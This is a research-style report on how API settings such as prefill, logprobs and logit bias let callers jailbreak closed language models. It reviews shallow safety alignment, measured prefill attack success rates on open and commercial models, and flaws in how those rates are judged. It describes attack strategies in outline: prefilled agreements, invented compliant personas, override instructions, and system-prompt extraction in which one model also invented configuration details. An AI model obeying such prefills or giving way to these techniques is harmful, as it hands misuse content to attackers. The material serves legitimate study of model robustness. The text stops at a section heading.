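# How API controls on closed AI models enable attacks that usually need the weights

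## What an API shows and hides, compared with holding the weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and interfere with it as it runs. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their main models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) private. They sell use of these closed models through apps and an application programming interface (API), a service that lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers.

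Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to answer them anyway, and some of the strongest methods read or change the model's internals as it runs. Keeping the weights private should rule those out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, and that providers of closed models can control and monitor use more closely. But companies have also sold API settings that are useful for ordinary programming and give callers some of the access that comes with holding the weights.

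### How a model produces text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. The vocabulary is large: about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4, according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and 201,088 for the two open-weight models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Given the text so far, the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_l$ into probabilities:

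$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens, with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits add up to 172.22, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the token's probability.

| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blick | 5 | 148.41 | 86.18% | −0.15 |
| dorv | 3 | 20.09 | 11.66% | −2.15 |
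| mup | 1 | 2.72 | 1.58% | −4.15 |
| zan | 0 | 1.00 | 0.58% | −5.15 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the probability, which API documentation calls the logprob. Log-probabilities differ from one another by the same amounts as the logits (2, 2 and 1), so someone who sees only the log-probabilities knows the logits except for a single unknown constant added to all of them.

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Because of sampling, the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Most APIs let the caller set a temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "blick" rises to about 98%, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 63%.

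The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Each choice therefore depends on all the earlier ones. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) writes the probability of the next token as $P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. This probability does not depend on who wrote $y_{<t}$. If someone else supplies the first $k$ tokens, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, the model draws the next one from $P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$, as if it had chosen the opening itself. The supplied opening is called a prefill, and it matters for safety because refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer.

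### Chat templates, roles and refusals

A model that has had only its first round of training continues text instead of answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then a run of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later training stages, gave the name and the dates in office, then stopped.

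Part of that later training teaches the model a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens showing where each message begins and ends and who it came from. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* lists the usual roles as system (standing instructions), user and assistant (the model's own messages). The conversation is still one long sequence of tokens, and the model writes a reply because the last marker opens an assistant message. Google's report on its open-weight Gemma models, *Gemma* (2024), warns that text without the markers is unlike what the tuned model saw in training and will probably get worse output. *ChatBug* (2024) found that altering the template, or writing a few tokens into the assistant's part of it, also weakened the safeguards of chat models.

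Refusal training tunes a model further, rewarding safe answers and teaching it to decline harmful requests. OpenAI has moved away from all-or-nothing refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how training for GPT-5 instead penalised unsafe output according to its severity and rewarded whatever help the model could safely give. Both methods instil learned tendencies in the weights that make harmful text less likely but still possible.

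### What the weights give, and what the API gives back

Someone running the model locally can intervene at any point in the generation loop. They can write the start of the answer themselves. Hugging Face's software has a setting that lets the user pass an unfinished assistant message, such as the opening characters of a JSON record, and strips the end marker so that the model continues from there. A local user can also read every logit at every step, change any of them before sampling, or give the model plain text without the chat template.

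Holding the weights also gives an attacker access to gradients and activations. A gradient measures how much an output would change if a number inside the model, or in its input, changed slightly. The attacker can use gradients to find which tokens to swap in a prompt to make a compliant answer more likely. Activations are the numbers the model computes between the input and the logits, and the attacker can edit them while the model is running.

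| Power of a weight holder | API control that restores part of it | What the caller still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the start of the answer | Prefill | Control over the template around it and over the company's filters |
| Read every logit | Logprobs | All but the few likeliest tokens |
| Change any logit | Logit bias | Unlimited changes; the company caps their number and size |
| Drop the chat template | Raw completion endpoint | A say in which models the company serves this way |
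| Compute gradients | No direct counterpart | Everything |
| Read or edit activations | No direct counterpart | Everything |

The caps on the middle rows are fairly tight. *TASO* (2025), a paper on automated jailbreaks, gives OpenAI's limit on log-probabilities as 20 tokens per position, a tiny part of the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues recorded a limit of 300 tokens per request on OpenAI's logit bias, with each bias between −100 and 100. Even a small bias can have a large effect. In the toy model, adding 4 to mup's logit raises its probability from 1.58% to 46.7%, level with blick. OpenAI's reference page for its chat API, *Create chat completion*, says that a value like 100 should force a token and −100 should ban it. The same page warns that support for these settings varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models. Companies have repeatedly changed which controls they offer.

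Attackers can sometimes use an API to do indirectly what would otherwise require the weights. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) avoided the need for gradients by changing tokens at random and keeping the changes that raised one log-probability. Carlini and colleagues used API access to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models, which is a small part of their weights.

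The table also omits the separate filters that companies can put in front of and behind a closed model. A prefill or a logit bias doesn't switch these filters off. A person running an open-weight model can leave them out, as Struppek and colleagues point out. So even a caller with all four controls would be worse placed than someone with the weights.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

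Security researchers classify attackers by how much access they have to a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and studying outputs. White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access is everything in between. The paper's standard example is an attack guided by sampling probabilities, which a black-box attacker could not run.

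By that definition, an API that returns log-probabilities is grey-box, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classifies Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack as grey-box. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, also counts attacks on decoding settings as grey-box, which would cover logit bias. But papers use these terms inconsistently. *TASO* calls its attacker black-box even though the attacker gets log-probabilities, and Carlini and colleagues use "black-box" for models whose APIs offered both log-probabilities and logit bias. A paper that reports a black-box attack on GPT-4 may therefore have relied on more than text, so it helps to check which API settings it used.

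Prefill fits the scheme badly because the definitions mostly depend on what an attacker can read. Prefill lets the attacker write the start of the model's reply, but it reveals nothing about the model's internals. Andriushchenko and colleagues list their access to Claude as "Tokens", the lowest level in their table, although their attack on most Claude models depended on prefilling. Write access matters at least as much here as read access.

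Throughout this report, the attacker is assumed to be a paying API customer. They can use any setting the company offers, send as many requests as money and rate limits allow, read everything the API returns, and practise on open-weight models. They can't see the closed model's weights, gradients or activations, and they have no help from staff and don't break into servers. The company can monitor their account and close it.

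Many published robustness tests assume an attacker with less control than some APIs allow. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) models an adversary who submits a single prompt and sees the response. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, considers both black-box and white-box attackers but excludes prefilling to focus on failures arising from the model's own behaviour. That is a reasonable choice for a benchmark, but a good score on such a test is little evidence of how well a model resists attacks when its API accepts a prefill.

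### Attack success rates, and why they rarely compare

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate (ASR). They take a set of harmful requests, run the attack on each, and have a judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another model, decide whether the answer complied. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version as

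$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge passes at least one of up to } K \text{ answers to request } i\right]$$

The rate is the share of requests on which at least one try works. An attack that fails 99 times and then works once counts as a success, so the rate depends heavily on $K$, the number of tries allowed per request. If each try works independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 tries.

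This has misled people in practice. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a gradient-based rival on the same Llama 2 model. The 89% came from the best of 392 answers per request, the 31% from a single answer. They also sent unmodified requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high temperature, and got a success on 83% of them.

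The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases scored these attacks at 96.0%, while a model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were scored them at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 selected answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. No judge was always the strictest. A third, a trained classifier, scored a fiction-based attack at zero, while the grading model scored it at 37.3%.

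A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still report different attack success rates for them when the actual rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where attacks succeed half the time on both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one model, the judge correctly labels 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. On the other, it correctly labels 90% of successes and mislabels 30% of failures, so the reported rate is 60%.

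One set of requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Of its ten requests on political activities, they judged that only one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if answered. High scores on requests like these are also weak evidence about safety.

Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose results on Claude and GPT models come up repeatedly in this field, explain how they measured success. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave a score of 10 out of 10. They note that several of the earlier success rates listed beside their own come from different requests and sometimes a different judge. They also flag their 100% success rate on Claude 2.1 because the judge produced multiple false positives there.

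The most informative number is often the gap between an attack's success rate and that of a baseline given the same requests, judge and number of tries. Struppek and colleagues included such a baseline, sending every request 115 times with prefills (23 strategies in five variants each) and 115 times without. Without prefills, DeepSeek-R1 still gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests. With all the prefills available, nearly every model came close to 100%. Prefilling can therefore account for at most 17 points of DeepSeek-R1's final rate, even though that rate is similar to those of models that refused almost every request without prefills.

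## How writing the start of an answer weakens a model's refusals

Prefill is useful for getting output in a fixed format. Suppose a shop wants to extract the colour and size of a jumper from a customer's email and pass them to another program as JSON, a plain-text data format. A chat model may open with a polite sentence, which breaks the program that reads the answer. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends ending the request with an assistant message that contains only an opening brace, `{`. Claude then skips the preamble and continues the JSON.

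That advice doesn't work on newer Claude models. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, reports that from Claude 4.6 onwards the API returns an error for any request with a prefilled assistant message. Several other providers still offered prefilling in 2026.

### From request to token sequence

The caller sends a list of messages, normally ending with the user's, and the provider's software adds the marker that opens an assistant message. If the last message has the assistant role, the software puts its text after that marker and omits the marker that would close the message. In the shop's case, the sequence ends with the email, the marker that closes the user's turn, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and a brace, after which the model generates its first token.

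A model has only the tokens so far, with no separate record of which ones it generated and which were prefilled. If the prefill is an opening brace, a greeting is very unlikely to follow, because JSON in the training data almost never continues that way.

The caller could instead ask for JSON with no preamble, but that only makes a brace more likely as the first token, whereas a prefill makes it certain. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) make the same comparison for jailbreaks, citing earlier work which found that getting a model to reply positively works better than asking it to begin its reply in a certain way. They hypothesize that models learn from their first round of training to continue text coherently. Even if a model would most likely refuse a harmful request, it will plausibly go on to help when its reply already begins by agreeing to.

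### Shallow alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard explanation of why this works so well. It argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which it calls shallow safety alignment. The tests used 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Refusals had very uniform openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, began with either "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions. A Gemma model of similar size began with a single stock phrase on 96.7%. Fu, Su and colleagues find in *Steering Away from Refusal* that refusals also share a highly consistent probability distribution over the first token.

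Qi and colleagues then tried the reverse of a prefill attack. They took the base versions of the two models, which had no safety training, and started their answers with a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without this opening, and to 2.1% when its answer began with an apology and "but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. So even base models usually keep refusing once an answer starts with a refusal, and safety training can make a model look mostly safe by teaching it that opening phrase.

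To see whether real training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared the chat models with their base versions one token at a time. They needed text in which a harmful answer was already under way, so they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write answers to all 330 instructions. At each position in these answers, they measured how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities were, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

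$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model, respectively, give token $i$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

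This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because a chat model has also learned to answer questions, which its base version hasn't, and some of the early divergence could come from that. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) avoids much of this problem by comparing safe models with a jailbroken one. The divergence, averaged over 500 samples, was again largest at the initial tokens and shrank as the answer went on.

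### A worked example

A model can refuse almost every harmful request and still be easy to attack by prefilling. Suppose each answer to a harmful request begins with either a refusal or an agreement, and those that begin with a refusal stay refusals.

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with an agreement | 80% | 1% |
| Goes on to answer, once it has opened with an agreement | 95% | 90% |
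| Harmful answer without a prefill | 76% | 0.9% |
| Harmful answer with the agreement prefilled | 95% | 90% |

Without a prefill, the chat model looks very safe. It opens with agreement 1% of the time and goes on to give a harmful answer in 90% of those cases, so it gives a harmful answer 0.9% of the time overall. A caller who supplies the agreement skips the opening step and gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. The KL divergence between the two models is 1.54 at the opening step and 0.02 at the second, so almost all the effect of training is in the step that the caller can skip.

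By the same numbers, setting the temperature to 2 raises the chance that this chat model opens with an agreement from 1% to about 9%, so retrying can work without any prefill. Qi and colleagues give this explanation for an attack that only varies the sampling settings and draws many answers. The attack succeeded on 54.9% of their instructions against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

They also explain why ordinary training would barely change the second row. In supervised training, the model imitates answers written by people, and people don't naturally write an answer that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards or penalties for its own answers. Once it opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful continuations that would earn a penalty.

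### How success rises with the length of the prefill

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of prefilling by starting Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first tokens of harmful answers they had collected. Without a prefill, the model's rate of harmful answers was close to zero.

| Tokens prefilled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

The first five tokens of a harmful answer produced most of the increase in the attack's success rate, and going from 20 tokens to 40 added less than a percentage point. This is what one would expect if most of the model's protection is at the very start of its answer. But the attack still failed on 43% of the instructions when it supplied 40 tokens, so even this model had some protection later in the answer.

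Extra training on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer cut the 40-token figure to 4.5%, which is the strongest evidence that shallowness causes the weakness. Depth also varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training schedule suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did, and that the advantage persisted between token positions 20 and 100.

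Someone who holds the weights can undo refusals by fine-tuning the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six small updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The updates changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of the answer the most. An API caller with prefill can write those tokens directly, without changing any weights.

### Prefill attacks on newer open models

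Llama 2 dates from 2023, so developers have had time to respond. The 2026 prefill study by Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six developers with 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted only if two judge models, neither of which saw the prefill, both rated it strongly helpful.

The near-total success rates came from trying all 23 strategies on each request. An attacker using only the best strategy for each model, in five variants, still succeeded on 74% of requests against GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% against DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family, and in one Qwen3 family they were less resistant.

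Success depended heavily on the wording of the prefill. A generic agreement to help succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, averaged over six recent models. An agreement that named the topic reached 47.1%, and the best strategy, which imitated an internal system message, reached 73.7%. Prefills that scrambled the text did badly. These results don't fit the simplest version of shallow alignment, in which any opening that isn't a refusal should work. The prefill also has to make a harmful answer the natural continuation, and a model can easily follow a vague offer of help with a refusal.

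Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found the same sensitivity with much less effort. They tested 100 AdvBench requests with three prefills, all simple rewordings or reformattings of the same agreement. At least one of the three worked for 22% of requests on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. A trivial formatting change raised one prefill's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 61% to 98%. The researchers suggest that models may reject openings too unlike their usual style. None of the three models naturally began answers with "Sure", the usual opening in this kind of research, even when the request was harmless.

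Qwen3-8B seemed the least likely of the three to comply when nobody attacked it, and it was the easiest to jailbreak.

Gemma-7B is the case the theory does not easily explain. It often began with something close to the agreement and then switched to a refusal, sometimes incoherently. Qi and colleagues had found that KL divergence was concentrated early in the answer, as usual, in a Gemma model of this size, so that measurement alone would not have predicted such resistance. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis say they have no definitive explanation.

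Their comparison of computing time is more relevant to closed models. Their gradient attack has to search for a string that makes the model likely to open with an agreement, while a prefill simply supplies the agreement. The whole prefill experiment took about 7 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, against about 64 for the gradient attack on each request separately. The prefills also succeeded far more often, but this version of the gradient attack did poorly compared with published results, so the difference in computing time is the more reliable finding. A caller whose API accepts a prefill can skip the search, which is the step that requires the weights in this attack.

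Struppek and colleagues also compared prefill with abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights to remove its refusals. With five tries per request and no prefill, the edited version of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, answered 98.3% of requests, and the edited versions of the two Qwen3-Next models answered 91.6% and 78.2%. Prefill with all strategies reached roughly the same rates but took many more tries. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, rated the prefilled answers better in 86.9% of comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B, but rated the edited models' answers better in 85.8% and 92.2% for the two Qwen3-Next models. So on some models, an attacker with only prefill can do about as well as one who can edit the weights, but on others the answers are noticeably worse.

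### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer, with markers between the two. An attacker can prefill the reasoning, or try to end it early and prefill the answer.

When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of the reasoning, models such as DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking often produced harmful material in the reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because the reasoning already contained organised instructions or working code. That is fair when attackers run the model on their own machines, where they can read all the text. A customer of an API that hides the reasoning would see only the refusal, so these success rates would overstate the danger from such an API.

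GPT-OSS-120B was much more resistant when the researchers prefilled its reasoning. All the strategies together succeeded on 25% of requests. The model usually wrote a short explanation of why it couldn't help, then refused. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer instead, success rose to at least 99%. The reasoning had given the model another chance to refuse after the attacker's text ended, and without it the model was as vulnerable as an ordinary chat model.

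Skipping the reasoning made the model less capable. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500, but nearly all the prefills combined with empty reasoning lowered that score by 10 to 54 percentage points. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests call for facts more than reasoning, so this loss of capability may not offer much protection. They also wrote a prefill that imitated the model's own style of safety reasoning, which succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the MATH-500 score by only 4.8 points.

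The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was harder to cut short, because it mostly kept reasoning past a marker placed to end its reasoning. All the general strategies together reached a 75% success rate against it, the lowest among the large recent models compared. The best single strategy reached about 32%, and a prefill tailored to the model raised that to 54.8%. Reasoning clearly helps a model resist these attacks, but an attacker can recover much of the lost success rate by tailoring the prefill to that model.

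### What happens inside the model

Shallow alignment describes where in an answer refusals happen, but it doesn't explain why a model with a harmful request still in its context doesn't go back to refusing a few words later. Evidence from the internals of small open models counts against one possible explanation, that the prefill stops the model from recognizing the request as harmful.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting the answer with a short agreement, called a prefill, cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The requests the model then answered scored 0.975 on the probe, about the same as requests it refused without a prefill (0.966) and far above harmless ones (0.055). The prefill can't change a request's score, because the probe reads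 the end of the request and later tokens don't affect activations at earlier positions. But the high scores do rule out that the model complied because the requests had looked harmless.

Kwon then tried to restore refusals by adding the "harmful" signal to the model's activations at different points across the prefill and the 18 tokens after it. Adding the signal over the first half of this span restored refusals on 42% of requests, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it at double strength over the second half restored refusals on 6%, and adding it only at the first token restored them on 9%. So the outcome depended on an early window of several tokens, which supports Qi and colleagues' account and makes it more precise. Random changes to the activations also restored some refusals, so only part of the effect came from the signal itself.

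Another of Kwon's tests suggests that the prefill works in that window mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue text, which is also what makes the JSON brace work. Models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens, and Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the prefill. In a base model, this reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left them at 64%. The base model had no safety training, so the prefill could not have been switching off trained refusals.

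In a chat model, this tendency competes with refusal training. When Kwon weakened the prefill until the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, the strength of the harm signal partly predicted which requests it refused. A stronger or better-fitting opening overcomes refusal more often, which fits competition better than an account in which the prefill makes the model skip refusal. These experiments come from one researcher, and the most detailed ones used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The base-model result held at 7 billion, but the balance may differ in a large commercial model.

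The chat template seems to matter too. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes taking the markers that open an assistant message, inserting them partway through an answer, and reading the model's activations there. These activations separated harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than activations at the answer's last word, and the separation grew as the answer got longer. So the information needed for a refusal is still available deep into a harmful answer, but it is clearest at the tokens that normally come just before a reply. With a prefill, the model starts generating after those tokens, partway through the reply.

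## Prefill jailbreaks of Claude, Gemini and GPT models

In 2024, when Anthropic's API still accepted prefills, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion reported a 100% attack success rate on every Claude model they tested, from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two years later, a security company tested newer commercial models and found success rates between 0.5% and 15.7% wherever the API accepted the attack. Closed models probably became harder to jailbreak this way, but the two tests counted different things, so the real drop may be much smaller than the difference between those rates.

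### Claude in 2024

Anthropic's API returned no log-probabilities, so the researchers couldn't use the probability-guided search they ran against GPT models. Instead, they used transfer or prefill. Transfer, which meant sending Claude a prompt that the search had produced against GPT-4, produced the 100% figures for Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Prefill produced those for Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

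Ordinary text in the user's message jailbroke Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, so blocking prefills would not have protected them. Keeping their log-probabilities private didn't protect them either, because log-probabilities from another company's API guided the search for that text.

Even on the other four models, prefill was only part of the attack. The researchers put each request inside a long template written to push a model towards compliance, added the prefill, and allowed repeated tries. The 100% figure is for this combination on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, so it doesn't show how well a short prefilled agreement would have worked after a plainly worded request. The figure for Claude 2.1 is even less reliable because of the judge's false positives.

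These results are history: Anthropic released all six models in 2023 or 2024.

Attackers can optimize the wording of the opening automatically. By 2025, one method that did this had reached success rates of up to 99.82% on AdvBench requests in a test of six models. It also substantially raised the success rates of other jailbreaks when combined with them. Because the 99.82% figure is a maximum over several models, it is poor evidence about any particular closed model.

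### Anthropic's own tests in 2025

By September 2025, Anthropic regarded prefill as only a minor avenue for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, automated investigators (language models set to look for bad behaviour) tried prefills hundreds of times, mostly in misuse scenarios. Prefilling a general agreement to help had almost no effect on recent Claude models, which immediately turned the reply into a refusal. Prefills that already contained some harmful information, such as the first steps of a procedure, occasionally worked, but even then the model usually added only a few harmful words before refusing.

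The more specific openings also worked better in the open-weight tests by Struppek and colleagues, where success rates were far higher. Llama-2-7B-Chat had often continued a harmful answer when given only its first few tokens, but the Claude models usually refused even after the prefill had begun the answer. Their refusals were evidently no longer confined to the opening of an answer.

Anthropic rated Sonnet 4.5's vulnerability to prefill as "very low but not negligible", about the same as Sonnet 4's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November, describes further improvement. Attempts to get high-stakes information, such as details about weapons of mass destruction, consistently failed. Attempts to get less dangerous but clearly harmful material, such as fake grassroots posts for social media, rarely succeeded and typically produced a few words before a refusal.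 Anthropic still called the model somewhat vulnerable to non-catastrophic misuse through prefill.

These findings come from an automated audit in which an auditor model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts from one of about 600 written scenarios and talks to the model under test. The auditor can set the system prompt, write part of the tested model's reply, invent the results of tool calls, or rewind the conversation and try something else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scores the transcript on more than twenty measures. One of them, "prefill susceptibility", covers concerning behaviour after the auditor has supplied an incomplete reply. Each scenario is run three times, which makes about 1,800 investigations per model.

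The resulting score is an average over all the investigations, including many about flattery, whistleblowing and other matters that need no prefill, so it isn't an attack success rate. A low average could mean that prefills rarely work or that the auditor rarely used them. Comparisons between models are more informative because each model faced the same scenarios, and Opus 4.5 did better than earlier Claude models. Anthropic built the test, ran it on its own products and used its own model to grade the results, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

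The improvement hasn't been steady. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefill attacks than Sonnet 4.6, although it did better on misuse overall.

### The TrendAI test of April 2026

Kien Do compared models from several companies using AI Scanner, a product Trend Micro sells under its TrendAI brand. The scanner sent each model 420 probes, using 14 variants of the attack. Some variants were simple statements of agreement taken from Dotsinski and Eustratiadis. Others set up a compliant persona over several messages, told the model to ignore its instructions, or began the reply in a format such as a numbered list or JSON. The probes were designed to elicit either malicious code or the model's system prompt.

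| Model | Served through | Successes in 420 probes | Success rate per probe | Possible success rate per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | 66 | 15.7% | 17–100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Google Vertex AI | 35 | 8.3% | 10–100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-hosted | 14 | 3.3% | 3–47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | 13 | 3.1% | 3–43% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | 6 | 1.4% | 3–20% |
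| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Self-hosted | 3 | 0.7% | 3–10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | 2 | 0.5% | 3–7% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | Google Vertex AI | 0 (blocked) | 0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AWS Bedrock | 0 (blocked) | 0% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWS Bedrock | 0 (blocked) | 0% | Not tested |

The last column is a calculation from Do's counts. Do divided successes by probes, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues counted a request as broken if any try worked. If the scanner sent 30 requests in each of 14 variants, Gemini's 66 successes could have covered anywhere from 5 to all 30 requests, so an attacker who tried every variant would have succeeded on 17% to 100% of the 30. If every probe had the same independent 15.7% chance of working, 14 tries would break about 91% of requests. The same calculation gives about 70% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 18% for GPT-4o.

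So the results for Gemini and Claude are consistent with a very high success rate by the 2024 measure, but the GPT results are not, because GPT-4o's six successes could cover at most six requests.

The exact design is unclear. Do describes 30 prompts for each of the two objectives. With 14 variants, that would make 840 probes rather than 420. If each of the 60 requests was tried with seven variants, the total would be 420 and the range for Gemini would be the same. The article refers to 11 models but lists results for ten, and it names only 13 of the 14 variants. These slips don't overturn the main findings, but the article is a vendor's account of its own product and doesn't explain how the scanner classified answers as successes.

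The three scores were 0% because the services' APIs rejected any request that ended with an assistant message, and the attack never reached the models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0% through AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, but the attack succeeded on 90% of requests to the same model in Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's tests.

### What counted as a success

The open-weight models' scores are the best reason to doubt the low rates. In Do's test, attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded in only 3.3% of probes, and on at most 47% of requests by the calculation above. In Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's test, a single prefill ending in a line break worked on 98% of requests against the smaller Qwen3-8B. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, because Struppek and colleagues found that larger models are generally no more resistant. The choice of requests, the wording of the prefills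 or the judging probably lowered the scores in Do's test, and would have lowered closed models' scores too.

The two objectives are also narrow. In one of the successes that Do shows, a model wrote a one-line script that makes a browser display a message box. This is the standard classroom demonstration of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser, and many models would probably write it for a student who asked. In another, a model revealed a system prompt of two ordinary sentences, then invented configuration details. Neither is much like the weapons requests that Anthropic and Struppek and colleagues used.

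Do reports no success rate for the same requests without a prefill, so it is unclear how much of the 15.7% or the 8.3% the prefill caused. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis did make that comparison, and the models they tested refused more than 93% of the requests without the attack.

Many of the probes included more than a prefill. Most of the successes came from the persona variants. The caller first told the model that it was an unrestricted assistant or in a debugging mode, then inserted a complete assistant message in which the model appeared to agree, and then sent the request with a prefill. This approach was the most effective against Claude 4 Sonnet. Prefills that simply agreed to the request did poorly against models with stronger safety training, which matches Anthropic's finding that general prefills barely affected recent Claude models.

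That helps reconcile Do's result for Claude 4 Sonnet with Anthropic's. Both results are for the same model, which Anthropic calls Claude Sonnet 4 and rates as having very low vulnerability. A persona and an invented agreement, combined with fairly mild requests, could easily succeed on 8.3% of probes against a model that refuses weapons requests after a prefill.

Both of GPT-4o-mini's successes came from a variant that asked the model to repeat a harmful request word for word and prefilled its answer with an agreement. An answer that only repeats the request is harmless, but an automatic judge may still count it as a success. Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem with answers that only translated the request back into English. Do's paper doesn't print the two answers, so they may have been real jailbreaks, but two cases are too few to rank the model. If GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were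 equally vulnerable, eight successes would split six to two or more unevenly about 29% of the time.

### Did the GPT models continue the prefill?

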